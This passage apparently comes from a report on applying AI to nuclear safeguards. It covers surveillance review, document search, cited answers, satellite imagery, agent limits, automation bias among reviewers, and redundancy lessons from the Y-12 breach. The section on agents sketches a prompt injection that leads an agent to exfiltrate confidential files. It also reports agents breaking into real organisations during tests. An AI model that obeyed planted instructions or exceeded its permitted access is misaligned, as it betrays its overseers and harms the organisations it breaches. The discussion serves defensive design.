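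Participants at the IAEA's January 2025 workshop thought the agency should explore such models for detecting unexpected movements, because they can give useful results with few labelled examples. General models have improved since 2023, when the JRC team gave its reasons for using one small model per camera, so those reasons may now be weaker. An inspectorate could test this by running both kinds of model on footage that inspectors have already reviewed in full. If both are limited to the same number of selected events, the one that misses fewer relevant events is better. The footage should include at least one movement that nobody would think to describe in a prompt.

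### Ranking documents

The IAEA collects scientific papers, news, trade data and other public information to look for undeclared activities. *AI for Nuclear Safeguards Verification* (Parada, Martindale and colleagues, 2024), a report from Oak Ridge National Laboratory, describes the process. A program called the Open-Source Information System gathers material from the web, and analysts review it, label it and store the relevant items in a library. They search scientific publications for signs that a State's research does not fit its declarations.

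These searches depend on particular words. A researcher working on enrichment centrifuges could describe the work as a study of thin rotating cylinders, and a search for "centrifuge" would not find it. The IAEA has built prototypes that predict how relevant a new document is and sort documents by the step of the nuclear fuel cycle they concern.

Such a ranking tool has the same problem with discarded cases as image review, on a larger scale. Suppose 10,000 documents arrive in a month, 20 of them relevant, and analysts read the 500 that the software ranks highest. If those 500 include 18 of the relevant documents, the tool has cut the reading by 95% and missed 10% of the relevant material. Analysts would have to read the remaining 9,500 documents to know that it had missed two.

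Analysts can instead hide older documents of known relevance among the new ones and see where the software ranks them. Some of these documents should be in languages and on subjects that were missing from the training data. Otherwise the test only shows that the software can find documents similar to those analysts have already found.

Inspectorates can check states' declarations with simpler software. Checking that this year's opening inventory equals last year's closing inventory requires only subtraction, and a language model would add only the risk of error. The IAEA's workshop summary recommends considering smaller, more transparent models for finding and classifying text, and notes that they sometimes outperform large ones. They also need less computing power, so an inspectorate can more easily run them on its own machines. Analysts can also more easily find out why these models ranked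 one document above another.

### Answers that cite their sources

Large language models are more useful when an analyst has a question rather than a search term. But on its own, a model can use only what it learned in training and what the user puts in the prompt. It can also hallucinate, which means that it gives a plausible answer that is wrong. Parada and colleagues recommend looking at retrieval-augmented generation, in which the model answers from documents that the system has retrieved:

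1. Software divides the library into short passages and turns each one into a list of numbers that represents its meaning.
2. It does the same with the analyst's question and finds the passages with the most similar lists.
3. It adds those passages to the prompt.
4. The model writes an answer from them, with references.

With retrieval, adding or removing a document changes only the database, whereas retraining the model would be slow and expensive. The analyst can also see which passages the model received. Parada and colleagues still expect retrieval to only partly solve the problem.

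For example, a State might declare in 2023 that it is planning a uranium conversion plant at a particular site, then report in 2025 that it has cancelled the project. An analyst later asks whether the State has a conversion plant there. If the search finds only the 2023 declaration, the model may answer that construction is planned and cite a genuine but outdated document. If the search finds both documents, the model may still describe the planned plant as a working one. If the library contains neither, the model may use a passage about a different site instead of reporting that it found no answer.

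A reviewer who opened the cited document would see that the model had confused a plan with a plant, but would not discover the missing 2025 report, because the model's claim matches the 2023 declaration. The source itself may also be false, and even a correct quotation from a forged news article is misleading. The IAEA's workshop summary warns that generative AI allows disinformation on an unprecedented scale.

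Testers therefore have to measure separately whether the system finds the right passages and whether it uses them properly. If the search succeeds for 90% of questions and the model then answers 95% of those correctly, only about 86% of all questions get a correct, properly supported answer. A better language model would fix at most the answering errors, which are less common here than the search failures.

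The test should also include questions that the library cannot answer. The IAEA summary describes "Knowing When You Don't Know" as a general problem in information retrieval. If the system declined to answer each of 100 unanswerable questions, the upper bound on its rate of invented answers would be about 3%. Separate tests should use questions whose evidence is present but hard to find, to check whether the system wrongly answers "no evidence found". That mistake would be particularly harmful in safeguards, because the analyst might take it as a sign that nothing is there.

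The workshop participants considered hallucination inevitable in the generative AI of the time and advised the agency to look for ways to detect it. They also suggested knowledge graphs, which store facts as links, such as one between a company and the laboratory it supplied with a pump. Software can check the model's answer against those links. Later models may hallucinate less, but their scores on public tests will not show how they handle technical declarations in many languages. Neither the workshop summary nor the Oak Ridge report gives an accuracy figure for a text tool in safeguards, so the case for these tools still rests mainly on their design.

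### Satellite images

Satellite analysis was the other near-term use that Parada and colleagues considered most achievable. The IAEA acquired 556 images in 2017, 1,951 in 2019, and between about 1,250 and 1,800 a year from 2020 to 2023. Analysts use them to check declared site layouts, look for new construction or mining, and see whether a plant is operating, for example from the vapour above a cooling tower.

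Change detection software compares two images of a place taken at different times. It can compare them pixel by pixel or by whole objects, such as buildings. The images may differ because of a new building, but also because of snow, longer shadows or a different satellite angle. Software that flags all these differences will miss little, but it will save analysts little time because they must sort through the irrelevant ones.

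Satellite images are plentiful, but labelled examples of nuclear activity are scarce because few hidden plants have been found and labelling takes expert knowledge. The next hidden plant also may not resemble the known ones. The workshop participants therefore recommended that the IAEA build its own benchmarks for satellite analysis under safeguards conditions. A good score on public images of ships and car parks would not show whether a model can detect a new ventilation stack on a laboratory.

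Such a benchmark could use declared sites whose construction dates the agency knows. A tester could assemble 200 pairs of images in which a relevant building appeared and 2,000 in which nothing relevant changed, covering different seasons, climates and viewing angles. All images of a site should go in either the training set or the test set, not both, so that the model cannot score well by memorizing sites.

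A benchmark made of declared sites would still leave out attempts at concealment. It would also need separate tests for different sensors, because a model that works well on ordinary photographs may fail on radar and thermal images. In its January 2026 priorities, the IAEA asked for outside help in using these two kinds of image.

Parada and colleagues also warn that a State might forge satellite images to incriminate another State or hide its own activities. People altered images long before generative AI. Parada and colleagues describe a Swedish agency that covered the headquarters of a government organisation with fields and trees in aerial photographs. AI can look for signs of manipulation, but it may fail on forgeries from an unfamiliar program, as morph detectors do. Ordering another image of the same place from a different satellite company is safer. The IAEA already examines information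 from third parties before relying on it. Its methods can be as simple as "google searches and common sense", a phrase the Oak Ridge report takes from a book by the agency's former head Mohamed ElBaradei.

### Limits on software agents

The tools described so far select material or answer questions. A software agent can also take actions, such as visiting websites, running programs, changing files or sending messages. An analyst can ignore a wrong answer from a search aid but can't take back a message that an agent has sent to the wrong person.

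Reliability is harder to achieve on tasks with many steps. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time will complete a 20-step task without a mistake only about 82% of the time. It may also take a different route on each attempt, so one successful test is weak evidence that the next run will succeed. Testers have to repeat each task many times and check the agent's actions as well as the result.

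An adversary can exploit an agent through the documents it reads. The author of a web page could include a hidden instruction to search the inspectorate's files for information on a certain State and send the results to an outside address. A search aid that followed the instruction might produce a strange answer, but an agent with access to both confidential declarations and the internet could carry it out. The risk would grow if an inspectorate gave an agent unrestricted access to a platform such as SGLake, where the IAEA plans to bring together information from many sources.

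Agents have also exceeded their limits without an outside attacker. METR, an evaluation organisation, reported in August 2026 that agents in an OpenAI security evaluation had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in July. Anadolu Agency reported that Anthropic's models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured tests.

The IAEA's workshop summary calls for robust guardrails, with several layers of protection, against unauthorised access, data manipulation and unintended behaviour. Inspectorates should not rely on an instruction in the prompt to restrict an agent, since the agent may misread it or a hidden instruction may override it. The computer system has to withhold permission for the restricted action. The table applies this to five inspectorate tasks.

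| Task | What the agent may do | What stays with a person |
|---|---|---|
| Searching the library | Read only the documents that the analyst using it may read | Checking the cited passages |
| Collecting web pages | Visit approved sites from a computer that holds no confidential data | Approving new sites |
| Labelling documents | Propose a label | Accepting it, with the old label kept |
| Ordering a satellite image | Draft the order | Sending it, because the order reveals which place interests the inspectorate |
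| Writing to a State | Collect the relevant documents | Writing and sending the letter |

An AI agent that collects web pages can reveal what an inspectorate is interested in. If it searches a small company's website for one type of valve 40 times in an evening, the company may guess who is searching and why. An inspectorate should therefore record and limit the agent's outgoing requests as well as its changes to the inspectorate's files, and someone on duty should be able to cut off its access immediately.

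## Does a human reviewer catch the system's mistakes?

Most of the protections described so far rely on a person to catch the software's mistakes. In 2026 the IAEA's Director General, Rafael Mariano Grossi, told NDTV, an Indian broadcaster, that the agency uses AI in its checks "with human-in-the-loop guarantees" and would never act without the critical eye of its experts. He also said that the agency needs technology because it cannot hire 50 more inspectors every time a new reactor starts up. These two aims conflict. The technology would save little work if the experts still examined everything as closely as before, but they cannot correct errors in material they no longer examine.

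### Four ways to put a person in the loop

The phrase "human in the loop" covers at least four arrangements, and they differ in which errors the person has any chance of catching.

| Arrangement | Example | Errors the person can catch |
|---|---|---|
| Decides with advice | An inspector examines every seal and also hears the software's opinion | Misses and false alarms, if she does her own examination |
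| Confirms each output | A vetting officer approves or rejects the software's finding on every file | Misses and false alarms, but only if he opens the original records |
| Sees only what the system flags | An inspector reviews the surveillance events that the software selected | False alarms only |
| Supervises and may interrupt | A guard watches a row of face-recognition turnstiles | Errors that become visible while there is still time to act |

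In the third arrangement, the reviewer never sees the images the software wrongly discards, so she can't catch those mistakes however skilled she is. Only a separate check, such as sampling the discarded images, can find them. This arrangement also saves the most work, so an inspectorate short of staff will find it attractive.

The supervising guard can see and stop a patrol robot that is about to hit someone, but he cannot see when the software has wrongly matched an impostor, who walks through the turnstile like any other employee.

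Grossi's assurance could be true of all four arrangements. It becomes informative only when the agency says which one it uses for each task.

### Misses are harder to catch than false alarms

Even a reviewer who sees every case may not notice the system's errors. *Effects of machine learning errors on human decision-making* (Matzen, Gastelum and colleagues, 2024) reports five online experiments at Sandia that tested this. Participants looked at pictures of ten grey letters on a cloudy background and decided whether one was a perfect T. The others were T-like shapes with the crossbar off centre.

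In the first experiment, people working alone found about 74% of the Ts and judged 80% of the pictures correctly. In the other experiments, a blue box marked the letter that a machine learning model had supposedly identified as a T. The model was imaginary, so the researchers could decide exactly how often and in what way it was wrong. They told participants that the boxes might not always be accurate.

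The boxes helped overall. In the second experiment, participants judged 96% of the pictures correctly with a model that was right 90% of the time. Even with a model that was right only half the time, they judged 87% correctly, which was better than without help. But when the model missed a T, people were less likely to find it than those who worked without help. The table shows how many of the model's misses they caught.

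| Condition | Model 70% accurate | Model 80% accurate | Model 90% accurate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed errors, participants with a record of good work | 66% | 67% | 52% |
| All errors are misses | 48% | 43% | 37% |
| Told to do their best on every picture | 28% | 20% | 30% |
| Told that pictures without a T matter most | 51% | 36% | 38% |
| Told to look out for Ts that the model missed | 30% | 31% | 32% |

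People caught false alarms much more often than misses. In the first condition with the 90% accurate model, for example, they caught 89% of the false alarms. A reviewer can check a false alarm with one look inside the box but has to search the whole picture to find a miss.

Matzen and colleagues also expected people to become less careful as the model improved. The evidence is mixed. In the second experiment, participants caught significantly fewer false alarms with a 95% accurate model than with a 50% accurate one. But the last three rows of the table show no steady decline, and in one later experiment people caught fewer false alarms with the least accurate model.

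The boxes made people worse at the cases that the software misses. A thief at a nuclear store can aim for those cases, so a higher average score offers little reassurance there.

The participants were online workers paid two dollars, not inspectors, so the percentages will not transfer to a safeguards office. Real conditions could well be harder, because six in ten of the pictures contained a T, while real diversions are extremely rare. The researchers also matched the pictures so that the Ts the model missed were no harder to see than the ones it found. In a real storage area, both the software and the guard may miss something in a dim corner.

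### Does expertise protect people?

Psychologists use the term automation bias for the tendency to accept a machine's output without adequate checking. *AI-Assisted Safety Assessment* (Stein, 2026) divides it into errors of omission, where people overlook something because the system did not flag it, and errors of commission, where they follow a wrong recommendation despite evidence against it.

Inspectors know much more about their work than online participants know about letters, so they might be less easily misled by the software's mistakes. *Cognitive Impacts of Computer Vision-Based Decision Support*, a paper by Gastelum, Matzen and colleagues for the IAEA's 2022 safeguards symposium, compared online novices with a small group of Sandia's nuclear fuel cycle experts. Both groups looked for cooling towers in photographs, with software that was right 80% of the time. When the software was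 wrong, the novices did worse than they had without it, but the experts did not. The experts still benefited when it was right.

Radiologists in one experiment often failed to catch an AI system's mistakes. *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), a review of AI's effects on medical reasoning, describes the study, in which Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones.

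The difference may be because a fuel cycle expert can recognise a cooling tower at once, while rating a mammogram requires judgement. Deciding whether a crane movement fits an operator's declaration is probably more like rating a mammogram. The Sandia expert group was also too small to support much confidence in its results. Gastelum and colleagues warn that inspectors may respond like novices when they meet unfamiliar equipment.

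Coram, Divis and colleagues (2024) found a similar problem in a task closer to an inspector's work. In *Trust Factors in Voice User Interfaces for International Nuclear Safeguards Inspectors*, they asked online participants to decide whether to keep or replace seals. A simulated voice assistant read out each seal's number and said whether the seal showed signs of tampering. It was right about tampering 80% of the time. When it was wrong, participants followed it about a third of the time, even though they reported fairly low trust in it and tended to underestimate its reliability. So a reviewer who says she is sceptical of the software may still follow it.

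### Rare events

People are also more likely to miss something when it is rare. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* (2025) recounts the original experiment, in which people missed 7% of targets when 50% of the pictures contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. Later researchers found the same effect in searches of baggage X-rays and mammograms, and among drivers looking for road hazards.

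People miss more targets when targets are rare, and the usual explanation, that they stop searching sooner, may be incomplete. In *No stone unturned* (2026), participants who turned virtual cubes to look for a T missed more Ts when Ts were rare, but did not give up any faster. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, studied 60 people and attribute most such misses to mind wandering. If they are right, an inspector can spend long enough on every frame and still miss what is there.

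The rarity of relevant events affects the four arrangements differently. A reviewer who searches all the footage is looking for an event that may not happen during her career. A reviewer who sees only the flagged events encounters relevant ones more often, because the software has removed most of the empty footage.

### Which remedies work?

Planted test cases are among the best-supported ways to help reviewers catch mistakes. Airports already use them to train and monitor screeners, projecting images of fictitious weapons into X-rays of real bags. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) tested whether planted cases help people find real targets. In one experiment, 32 students searched for two rare letters. They found 68.0% of the real targets without planted cases and 75.6% with them.

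In a larger experiment with 160 students, however, planted targets had no effect on how well students found a type of target that was never planted. Eye tracking suggested that the planted targets drew students' eyes towards similar-looking items but did not make the search more thorough. With or without them, students looked at only about 17 of a picture's 24 items before deciding that it contained no target. Planting pictures of fuel casks should therefore help inspectors notice casks, but probably not someone carrying fuel in a toolbox.

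Planted targets also made up a quarter of the pictures in that experiment. Matching that share in a review of 700 surveillance events would mean adding more than 230 planted events. Becker and colleagues think planted targets work by making targets seem more common, so a few might not be enough.

In the seal experiments, people were also less likely to follow the assistant's mistakes if it stated its confidence, and words such as "medium confidence" worked about as well as percentages such as 70%. But the same people were more likely to overlook a wrong seal number, seemingly because the extra information focused them on tampering. A site could have the inspector confirm the number before she hears anything about tampering. Displaying the assistant's confidence also depends on figures of the kind that Adelard advises against relying on.

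Explanations of an AI's output have a poor record of helping reviewers catch its mistakes. *From model failure to system harm* (2026) cites a randomised study of 457 clinicians in which systematically biased AI reduced diagnostic accuracy by 11.3 percentage points, and adding image-based explanations did not significantly help. In the seal task, Gastelum, Divis and colleagues found that people trusted the assistant more when it said where it had detected tampering (*Trust in a Safeguards Voice User Interface*, 2024). They note that such information can build trust without improving performance, which is undesirable if the assistant is wrong.

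The effect of a warning depends on its wording. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (2026) reports that people picked up less of an AI's bias when they were warned. In the Sandia letter experiments, a general warning about model errors worked better than asking people to do their best, but telling them to look out for misses brought no significant improvement. The most effective instruction was that pictures without a T mattered most, whatever the model indicated. People given this instruction spent longer on pictures with no box. An inspectorate could easily copy this by telling reviewers that their main job is to confirm that nothing happened in the unflagged footage, provided they see that footage.

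Stein recommends that, for conclusions with a significant effect on safety, a qualified reviewer should form an opinion before seeing the AI's answer. He offers no trial of this, but the Sandia results give it some indirect support. Suppose software misses 10% of relevant images and the reviewer accepts everything it flags correctly. Using the rates from the first two experiments, the final share of missed images would be:

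- 10% if the reviewer sees only what the software flags
- 4.8% if she searches every image with the software's boxes visible and catches 52% of its misses
- 2.6% if she searches every image before the boxes appear and catches 74% of them

The last figure is probably too favourable for real work, where the same images are often hard for both the reviewer and the software. Searching the images before seeing the software's answer also takes as long as working without software, so Stein would reserve this method for cases where an undetected error would have serious consequences. The software should hide its answer until the reviewer has saved hers, because she cannot forget a suggestion she has seen.

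Evidence is mixed on whether a second reviewer helps. Becker and colleagues cite one study in which having two people search reduced the tendency to miss rare targets and another in which it did not. If two reviewers each independently caught 52% of the software's misses, together they would catch 77%. The gain would be much smaller if the second reviewer had seen the first one's answer, or if both overlooked the same difficult images, which can happen even when neither sees the other's answer.

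Rotating reviewers makes sense if wandering attention causes misses, but that reasoning does not prove that rotation works. Other plausible fixes have failed in tests. Becker and colleagues report that neither showing people which parts of a picture they had not yet looked at nor making them wait before answering solved the problem. A site that introduces rotation should compare catch rates before and after.

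Gastelum and colleagues would also make the software more sensitive, because people find false alarms easier to correct than misses. This is the only remedy here that helps a reviewer who sees only what the software flags. However, Matzen and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which frequent false alarms slowed people down and harmed their other work.

### Lost skills and shared signatures

Most experiments on automation bias last about an hour, but a reviewer may use the same system for years. Stein, of the Breakthrough Institute, a Washington research organisation, considers what could happen over years of AI-assisted nuclear safety reviews. He argues from aviation, medicine and defence, and accepts that direct evidence from AI-assisted nuclear review is limited.

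His first concern is loss of skill, which NPSA also warns about. Reviewers who are out of practice may be unable to judge whether the software has done the task well. In image review, an inspector who used to go through 700 events every six months learned what an ordinary day at the site looks like. One who sees only 11 has far fewer chances to learn this, and a new recruit may never learn it. Stein recommends regular reviews without AI. These would also show how many planted events the staff can find unaided. The inspectorate needs that figure to tell whether the software is making staff better or worse at finding them.

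Stein's second concern is that sharing responsibility among more signatories may not add protection, because each person who signs can assume that somebody else has checked. He cites an experiment in which teams were no better than individuals at noticing problems that the automation had failed to flag.

Suppose one reviewer, knowing that she alone is responsible, checks every output against the original data and catches 80% of the errors. The site then replaces her with three people who sign in turn. Each relies on the other two and properly checks only one output in five, again catching 80% of the errors in those. The chance that at least one of them catches a given error is:

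1 − (1 − 0.2 × 0.8)³ ≈ 41%

With these invented numbers, three signatures provide about half as much protection as one. The site could avoid this by giving each person a different task and having each signature cover only that task. One person might check the footage, another the operator's declaration and the third the reasoning. Stein also cites evidence that people make fewer automation errors when they feel personally accountable, and that merely following a procedure does not have the same effect.

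### An oversight specification that an auditor can check

The EU AI Act and data-protection law require human involvement in some decisions, but *Warning people about the risk of AI error* points out that they do not define adequate supervision. A site or inspectorate therefore has to write its own definition. The table gives one that an outsider could check.

| Requirement | What to write down | How to check it |
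|---|---|---|
| Authority | A named reviewer can reject an output or hold a case, and anyone who overrules her must give written reasons | Find cases where she did so and see what happened next |
| Time per case | A minimum time for each type of case and a maximum number per shift | Compare both limits with the system's logs |
| Access to raw data | The reviewer can open the original footage, records or measurements, including those the system did not flag | Ask her to retrieve an unflagged recording on the spot |
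| Override rate | The share of outputs that each reviewer changes, by type of case | Compare it with the software's error rate in independent tests |
| Catch rate | The share of planted errors that reviewers catch, with separate minimums for misses and false alarms | Plant a new set without warning |
| Freedom to disagree | Disagreement does not count against a reviewer's speed targets or appraisal | Interview reviewers privately and compare the appraisals of those who override often and rarely |

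Tests should determine how much time a reviewer gets for each flag. A reviewer with six hours for 400 flags can spend 54 seconds on each. If trials show that people need two minutes per flag to catch enough planted errors, she can review only 180, and the site needs more reviewers or fewer flags.

An override rate is easy to collect but doesn't show on its own whether reviewers catch errors. If the software is wrong in 50 of 1,000 outputs and reviewers change 50, they may have corrected every error, or they may have corrected 25 and made 25 correct outputs wrong. A very low rate is more informative, because reviewers who change only two of those 1,000 outputs must leave at least 48 errors uncorrected.

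The catch rate measures oversight more directly, but estimating it precisely takes many planted cases. A reviewer who catches 15 of 20 planted cases has a catch rate of 75%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 51% to 91%. With 75 of 100, the interval narrows to about 65% to 83%. In vetting, the planted cases should be files on invented people, so that no real employee comes under suspicion. In safeguards, staff must remove the planted cases before anyone draws a conclusion about a State.

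Reviewers who see only flagged cases can't catch the system's misses, so the site should record their catch rate for misses as zero. If the measured rate falls below the minimum, the site should stop counting the reviewer as a protection until the rate improves. On the three regulators' chart, the system then belongs with those that act before anyone can check them, even though a person still signs every output.

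## What should take over when the AI fails?

The right backup depends on whether anyone knows the AI has failed. If the server that runs the video software in the imagined storeroom goes down, the guards' screen goes blank, and a guard walks to the storeroom and watches the door. This is an announced failure, and the site needs a standby for it.

Now suppose the server keeps running, but an update has left the model unable to recognise one type of container. In this silent failure, the screen shows a normal picture with no flags, just as it does when nobody touches the shelves. A standby guard can't help because nobody knows to call her, so only an independent check can reveal the problem.

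A heartbeat, the regular signal that many computer systems send to show they are working, proves only that the program is running. A better automatic check gives the system something to detect, such as a small lamp that lights up in the camera's view at random times. If the software reports the lamp, the picture is live and the camera points the right way, but the model might still miss a container. Staging the removal of a container tests for that too. If the model can no longer detect a type of container at all, one staged removal of that type will reveal the failure. With weekly tests, the store would be unprotected for up to seven days before the failure was found, and for three and a half on average.

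### Two channels that each miss 5%

A second detection channel can catch what the first one misses. Suppose each channel misses 5% of removals and raises a false alarm on 1% of harmless clips. If their errors are independent and either channel can raise the alarm, the results are:

- misses: 0.05² = 0.25%
- false alarms: 1 − 0.99² ≈ 2%

If the alarm sounds only when both channels agree, false alarms nearly disappear, but misses rise to 1 − 0.95² = 9.75%. A site should therefore let either channel raise the alarm when it wants to catch thieves, but wait for both before accusing anyone.

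These figures depend on independence, and a common-cause failure defeats both channels at once. If a fifth of each channel's misses have a shared cause, about 1% of removals get past both whatever else happens, and each channel separately misses about 4% of the others. The combined miss rate becomes:

0.01 + 0.99 × 0.04² ≈ 1.2%

That is still about four times better than one channel, but nearly five times worse than the calculation for independent channels.

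| Alarm rule | Misses, independent | False alarms, independent | Misses, a fifth with a shared cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| One channel | 5% | 1% | 5% |
| Either of two | 0.25% | 2% | 1.2% |
| Both of two | 9.75% | 0.01% | 8.8% |
| Any of three | 0.01% | 3% | 1.0% |
| At least two of three | 0.7% | 0.03% | 1.5% |

A third channel of the same kind barely reduces the misses in the last column, because it shares the weakness of the other two. Removing that weakness would be a better use of the money.

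Paté-Cornell, Dillon and Guikema (2004), in *On the Limitations of Redundancies in the Improvement of System Reliability*, write that redundant components rarely fail independently, although adding one generally still makes the system more reliable. Yellman (2006), in *Redundancy in Designs*, divides related failures into two types. Some have a common external cause, such as a broken lamp that leaves two cameras in the dark. In others, one failure causes another, as when one program fills a shared server's disk and stops the other program.

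A site can look for shared causes of failure by testing both channels on the same staged removals. In 200 trials, each channel would miss about ten. If the misses were independent, both channels would miss the same removal 0.5 times on average, and the chance of three or more shared misses would be about 1.4%. A site that sees three or more should look for what those removals had in common.

### Pairs in nuclear practice

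Nuclear inspectors and guards have long used pairs of protections that fail in different ways. The IAEA's Safeguards Glossary describes dual containment and surveillance, in which two functionally independent devices cover each plausible diversion route, and no single kind of tampering or failure should defeat both. The pair can be two different types of seal, or a seal and a camera. The agency normally uses these pairs where material is hard to measure again, such as spent fuel in dry storage.

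A metal seal on a storage cask shows whether someone has opened the lid, and a camera shows whether someone has moved the cask. If a power cut stops the camera, the seal still works. A skilled forger might copy the seal, but would have to do it in view of the camera.

AI could accidentally undo this separation. If one model both examined photographs of the seals and reviewed the camera footage, a corrupted update could hide tampering with either. To keep the seals and cameras independent, an inspectorate should have different software, or a person, check each device.

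The two-person rule applies the same idea to people. Nobody may be alone with sensitive material or equipment, and each person must know enough about the job to recognise a wrong action by the other. A guard who cannot tell a routine transfer from a theft may see the theft but offers little protection against it. The rule also fails if the two people conspire, so it makes sense to change the pairs often and unpredictably.

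The usual substitute for a broken sensor is a guard, but guards can be insider threats too. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats* cites a database in which guards were responsible for 41% of insider thefts at guarded facilities outside the nuclear field. If a camera inside the store fails, the site should send two guards to watch in its place, because a dishonest guard sent alone could have the opportunity the camera was meant to prevent.

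Defence in depth extends this from pairs to a series of barriers. CNSC, UK ONR and US NRC describe it as several independent layers, so that safety never depends on one alone, however robust. They expect this approach to still apply to AI. A thief at the imagined site might have to get past vetting, the gate, the store's cameras, a radiation detector at the exit and the next stock check. If the gate and the store use the same supplier's vision model, the same trick may defeat both. The radiation detector would still work because it does not rely on images.

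### Do two AI models count as two channels?

Software engineers once hoped that if separate teams wrote the same program, the versions would fail independently. In 1986 the computer scientists John Knight and Nancy Leveson published a test of this idea. Students at two American universities, working separately, wrote 27 versions of a program from one specification, and Knight and Leveson ran each version on a million test cases.

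Most versions were very reliable individually, but two or more failed on the same input in 1,255 cases, far more often than would be expected if their failures were independent. In two of those cases, eight versions failed together. Different programmers made mistakes in the same places without copying each other, because some parts of the problem were harder than others.

AI models have more in common than those programs did, since developers often train them on overlapping data or start from the same pretrained model. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Kim, Garg and colleagues compared more than 350 language models. On one set of public test results, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. If two models chose wrong answers at random on a four-option question, they would agree a third of the time. Models from the same company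 made more similar errors, but larger and more accurate models tended to make the same mistakes even when they came from different companies.

The 60% figure comes from language models answering test questions or screening job applications, so it does not apply to video of a storeroom. The finding does show that buying from two suppliers is not enough to establish that the models are independent, and that replacing both models with better ones may make their remaining errors more alike.

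The protection a second channel adds depends on what it shares with the first. A copy of the same model on another server keeps the store covered if one server crashes, but it will miss the same removals as the original. A different model on the same camera may recognise a container that the first does not, but neither will work if someone covers the lens. A weight sensor under the shelf works in the dark and does not depend on the model's training data. It is also the sort of simple technology that regulators prefer. The sensor and the camera system should still have separate power supplies and send their alarms by separate routes.

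### The case against adding layers

More protection can also make a site less secure. The political scientist Scott Sagan argued this in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004), when many experts wanted more guards at American nuclear sites after the attacks of September 2001. Farnam Street's *An Introduction to the Mental Model of Redundancy (with examples)* quotes his three reasons at length.

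An extra component can bring down the others. Sagan's example is an airliner on which 40% of engine failures also destroy the remaining engines, for instance by fire. Suppose each engine has a 10% chance of failing, which is unrealistically high but keeps the numbers simple. With one engine, the chance of losing all power is 10%. With two it falls to 8.2%, but with three it rises to 11.5%, because any of the three engines could destroy the others. At a nuclear site, an additional guard could help thieves, and an additional AI program could crash the camera network or give an attacker a way into it.

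Another reason is social shirking, in which people rely on each other to do the work, as reviewers who sign in turn may. Guards may also become less vigilant when they have backup, whereas a camera works the same after another is installed.

The last is overcompensation, in which people who feel better protected take more risks. Sagan applies this to the 1986 explosion of the *Challenger* space shuttle. Engineers worried that cold weather would stop a rubber seal in the booster from working. Senior managers at the manufacturer dropped their support for a delay after an official reminded them of the backup seal, but the cold affected both seals.

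Bunn (2004), in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, accepts that guards affect each other's performance but questions how strongly. In Sagan's example of shirking, a lone guard is 75% effective, and each extra guard takes 15 percentage points off everyone's effectiveness. Bunn tried milder assumptions, in which each extra guard reduces the others' effectiveness by 15% or 5% of its current value. If one successful guard is enough, the chance that the force succeeds is:

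| Guards | Each loses 15 points | Each loses 15% | Each loses 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| 2 | 84% | 87% | 92% |
| 3 | 83% | 90% | 97% |
| 6 | 0% | 91% | Over 99% |

Under Sagan's assumption, two guards are the best number and six are useless, while under the mildest assumption six are almost perfect. Bunn notes that there is no public data on which assumption is right and recommends finding out through exercises with mock attackers. He adds that a small force may not have enough people for a two-person rule.

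Apostolakis (2004), in *Redundancy and nuclear security*, doubts that redundancy is a useful way to think about nuclear security and would start from the risk of particular attacks. That objection also applies to AI backups. For example, a guard outside a storage room does not duplicate a camera that watches the shelves, because she cannot see what an authorised person does inside.

A computer simulation partly supported Sagan's argument. *How a System Backfires* (Ghaffarzadegan, 2008) found that insiders among the new guards could reduce security and that shirking made this worse. An earlier version found that overcompensation did not reduce security by itself but left the site more vulnerable to insiders. The simulated site kept hiring guards without increasing its capacity to supervise them, so the result is a warning against adding guards without adding supervision. It gives little reason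 to think that a well-supervised larger force would be worse.

### What went wrong at Y-12

On 28 July 2012, three trespassers cut through three fences at Y-12, a US nuclear weapons site in Tennessee, and defaced the building that stores highly enriched uranium before any guard saw them in person. The site had planned to spend about $150 million on security that year. The DOE Office of Inspector General's *Inquiry into the Security Breach at the National Nuclear Security Administration's Y-12* (2012) describes failures in almost every layer of security.

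The alarms went off, but a fixed camera covering the area had been out of service for about six months. An officer inside the building instead used a movable camera, which the rules did not allow for this purpose. It showed the trespassers, but he did not notice them. Another officer silenced an alarm without looking outside. Guards who heard hammering on the wall assumed it was maintenance workers.

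The broken camera was an announced failure, listed in a daily report of faulty equipment that managers received. Guards, however, often learned of such faults only when they tried to use the device. DOE required repairs of critical equipment to start within 24 hours, but Y-12 did not class its cameras as critical. A senior contractor official at the site spoke of five to ten days and later called that a goal.

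One feature of another security device had also failed silently. The device was still sending a signal, which was all that staff had tested, and nobody knew when the feature had stopped working. The inspectors said it would probably have revealed the trespassers as soon as they entered the security zone. An AI system could fail in the same way if its daily check confirms only that the video is playing.

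Y-12 relied on compensatory measures, which are temporary substitutes for a protection that is out of service. Typically, the site sent an officer to look when an alarm sounded where a camera was broken. Federal officials believed they could not order repairs while a substitute was in place, and one said that cost could make substitutes permanent. A senior official thought that overusing them, together with false alarms, may have made the guards complacent. ExchangeMonitor's *Morning Briefing* (2023) reports that a separate DOE review also blamed camera outages, high false-alarm rates and the guards' response.

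Some of this fits Sagan's theory well. Headquarters had told Y-12 to plan for a smaller security budget, partly because of new technology, and the contractor ended nightly patrols inside buildings and reduced other patrols. This looks like overcompensation. Adding sensors also makes each one less effective when the same guards respond to all of them, because guards come to expect false alarms.

But removing layers would not have helped. During construction, the site had dropped plans for another barrier around the uranium building, and the inspectors concluded that the barrier would have complicated or delayed the intrusion and might have prevented it. The site needed working cameras, proper tests and guards who looked outside. Keeping layers independent and maintaining them is therefore a stronger answer to Sagan than removing them. Ghaffarzadegan reports that Yellman also thought Sagan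 had overemphasised the pitfalls of redundancy.

Maintenance has to include the connections between new and old equipment. In a follow-up, the DOE Office of Inspector General (2015) found that a new security system at Y-12 still used old sensors and alarm wiring. This mismatch significantly increased false or nuisance alarms. A site that connects AI to old cameras could easily repeat this mistake.

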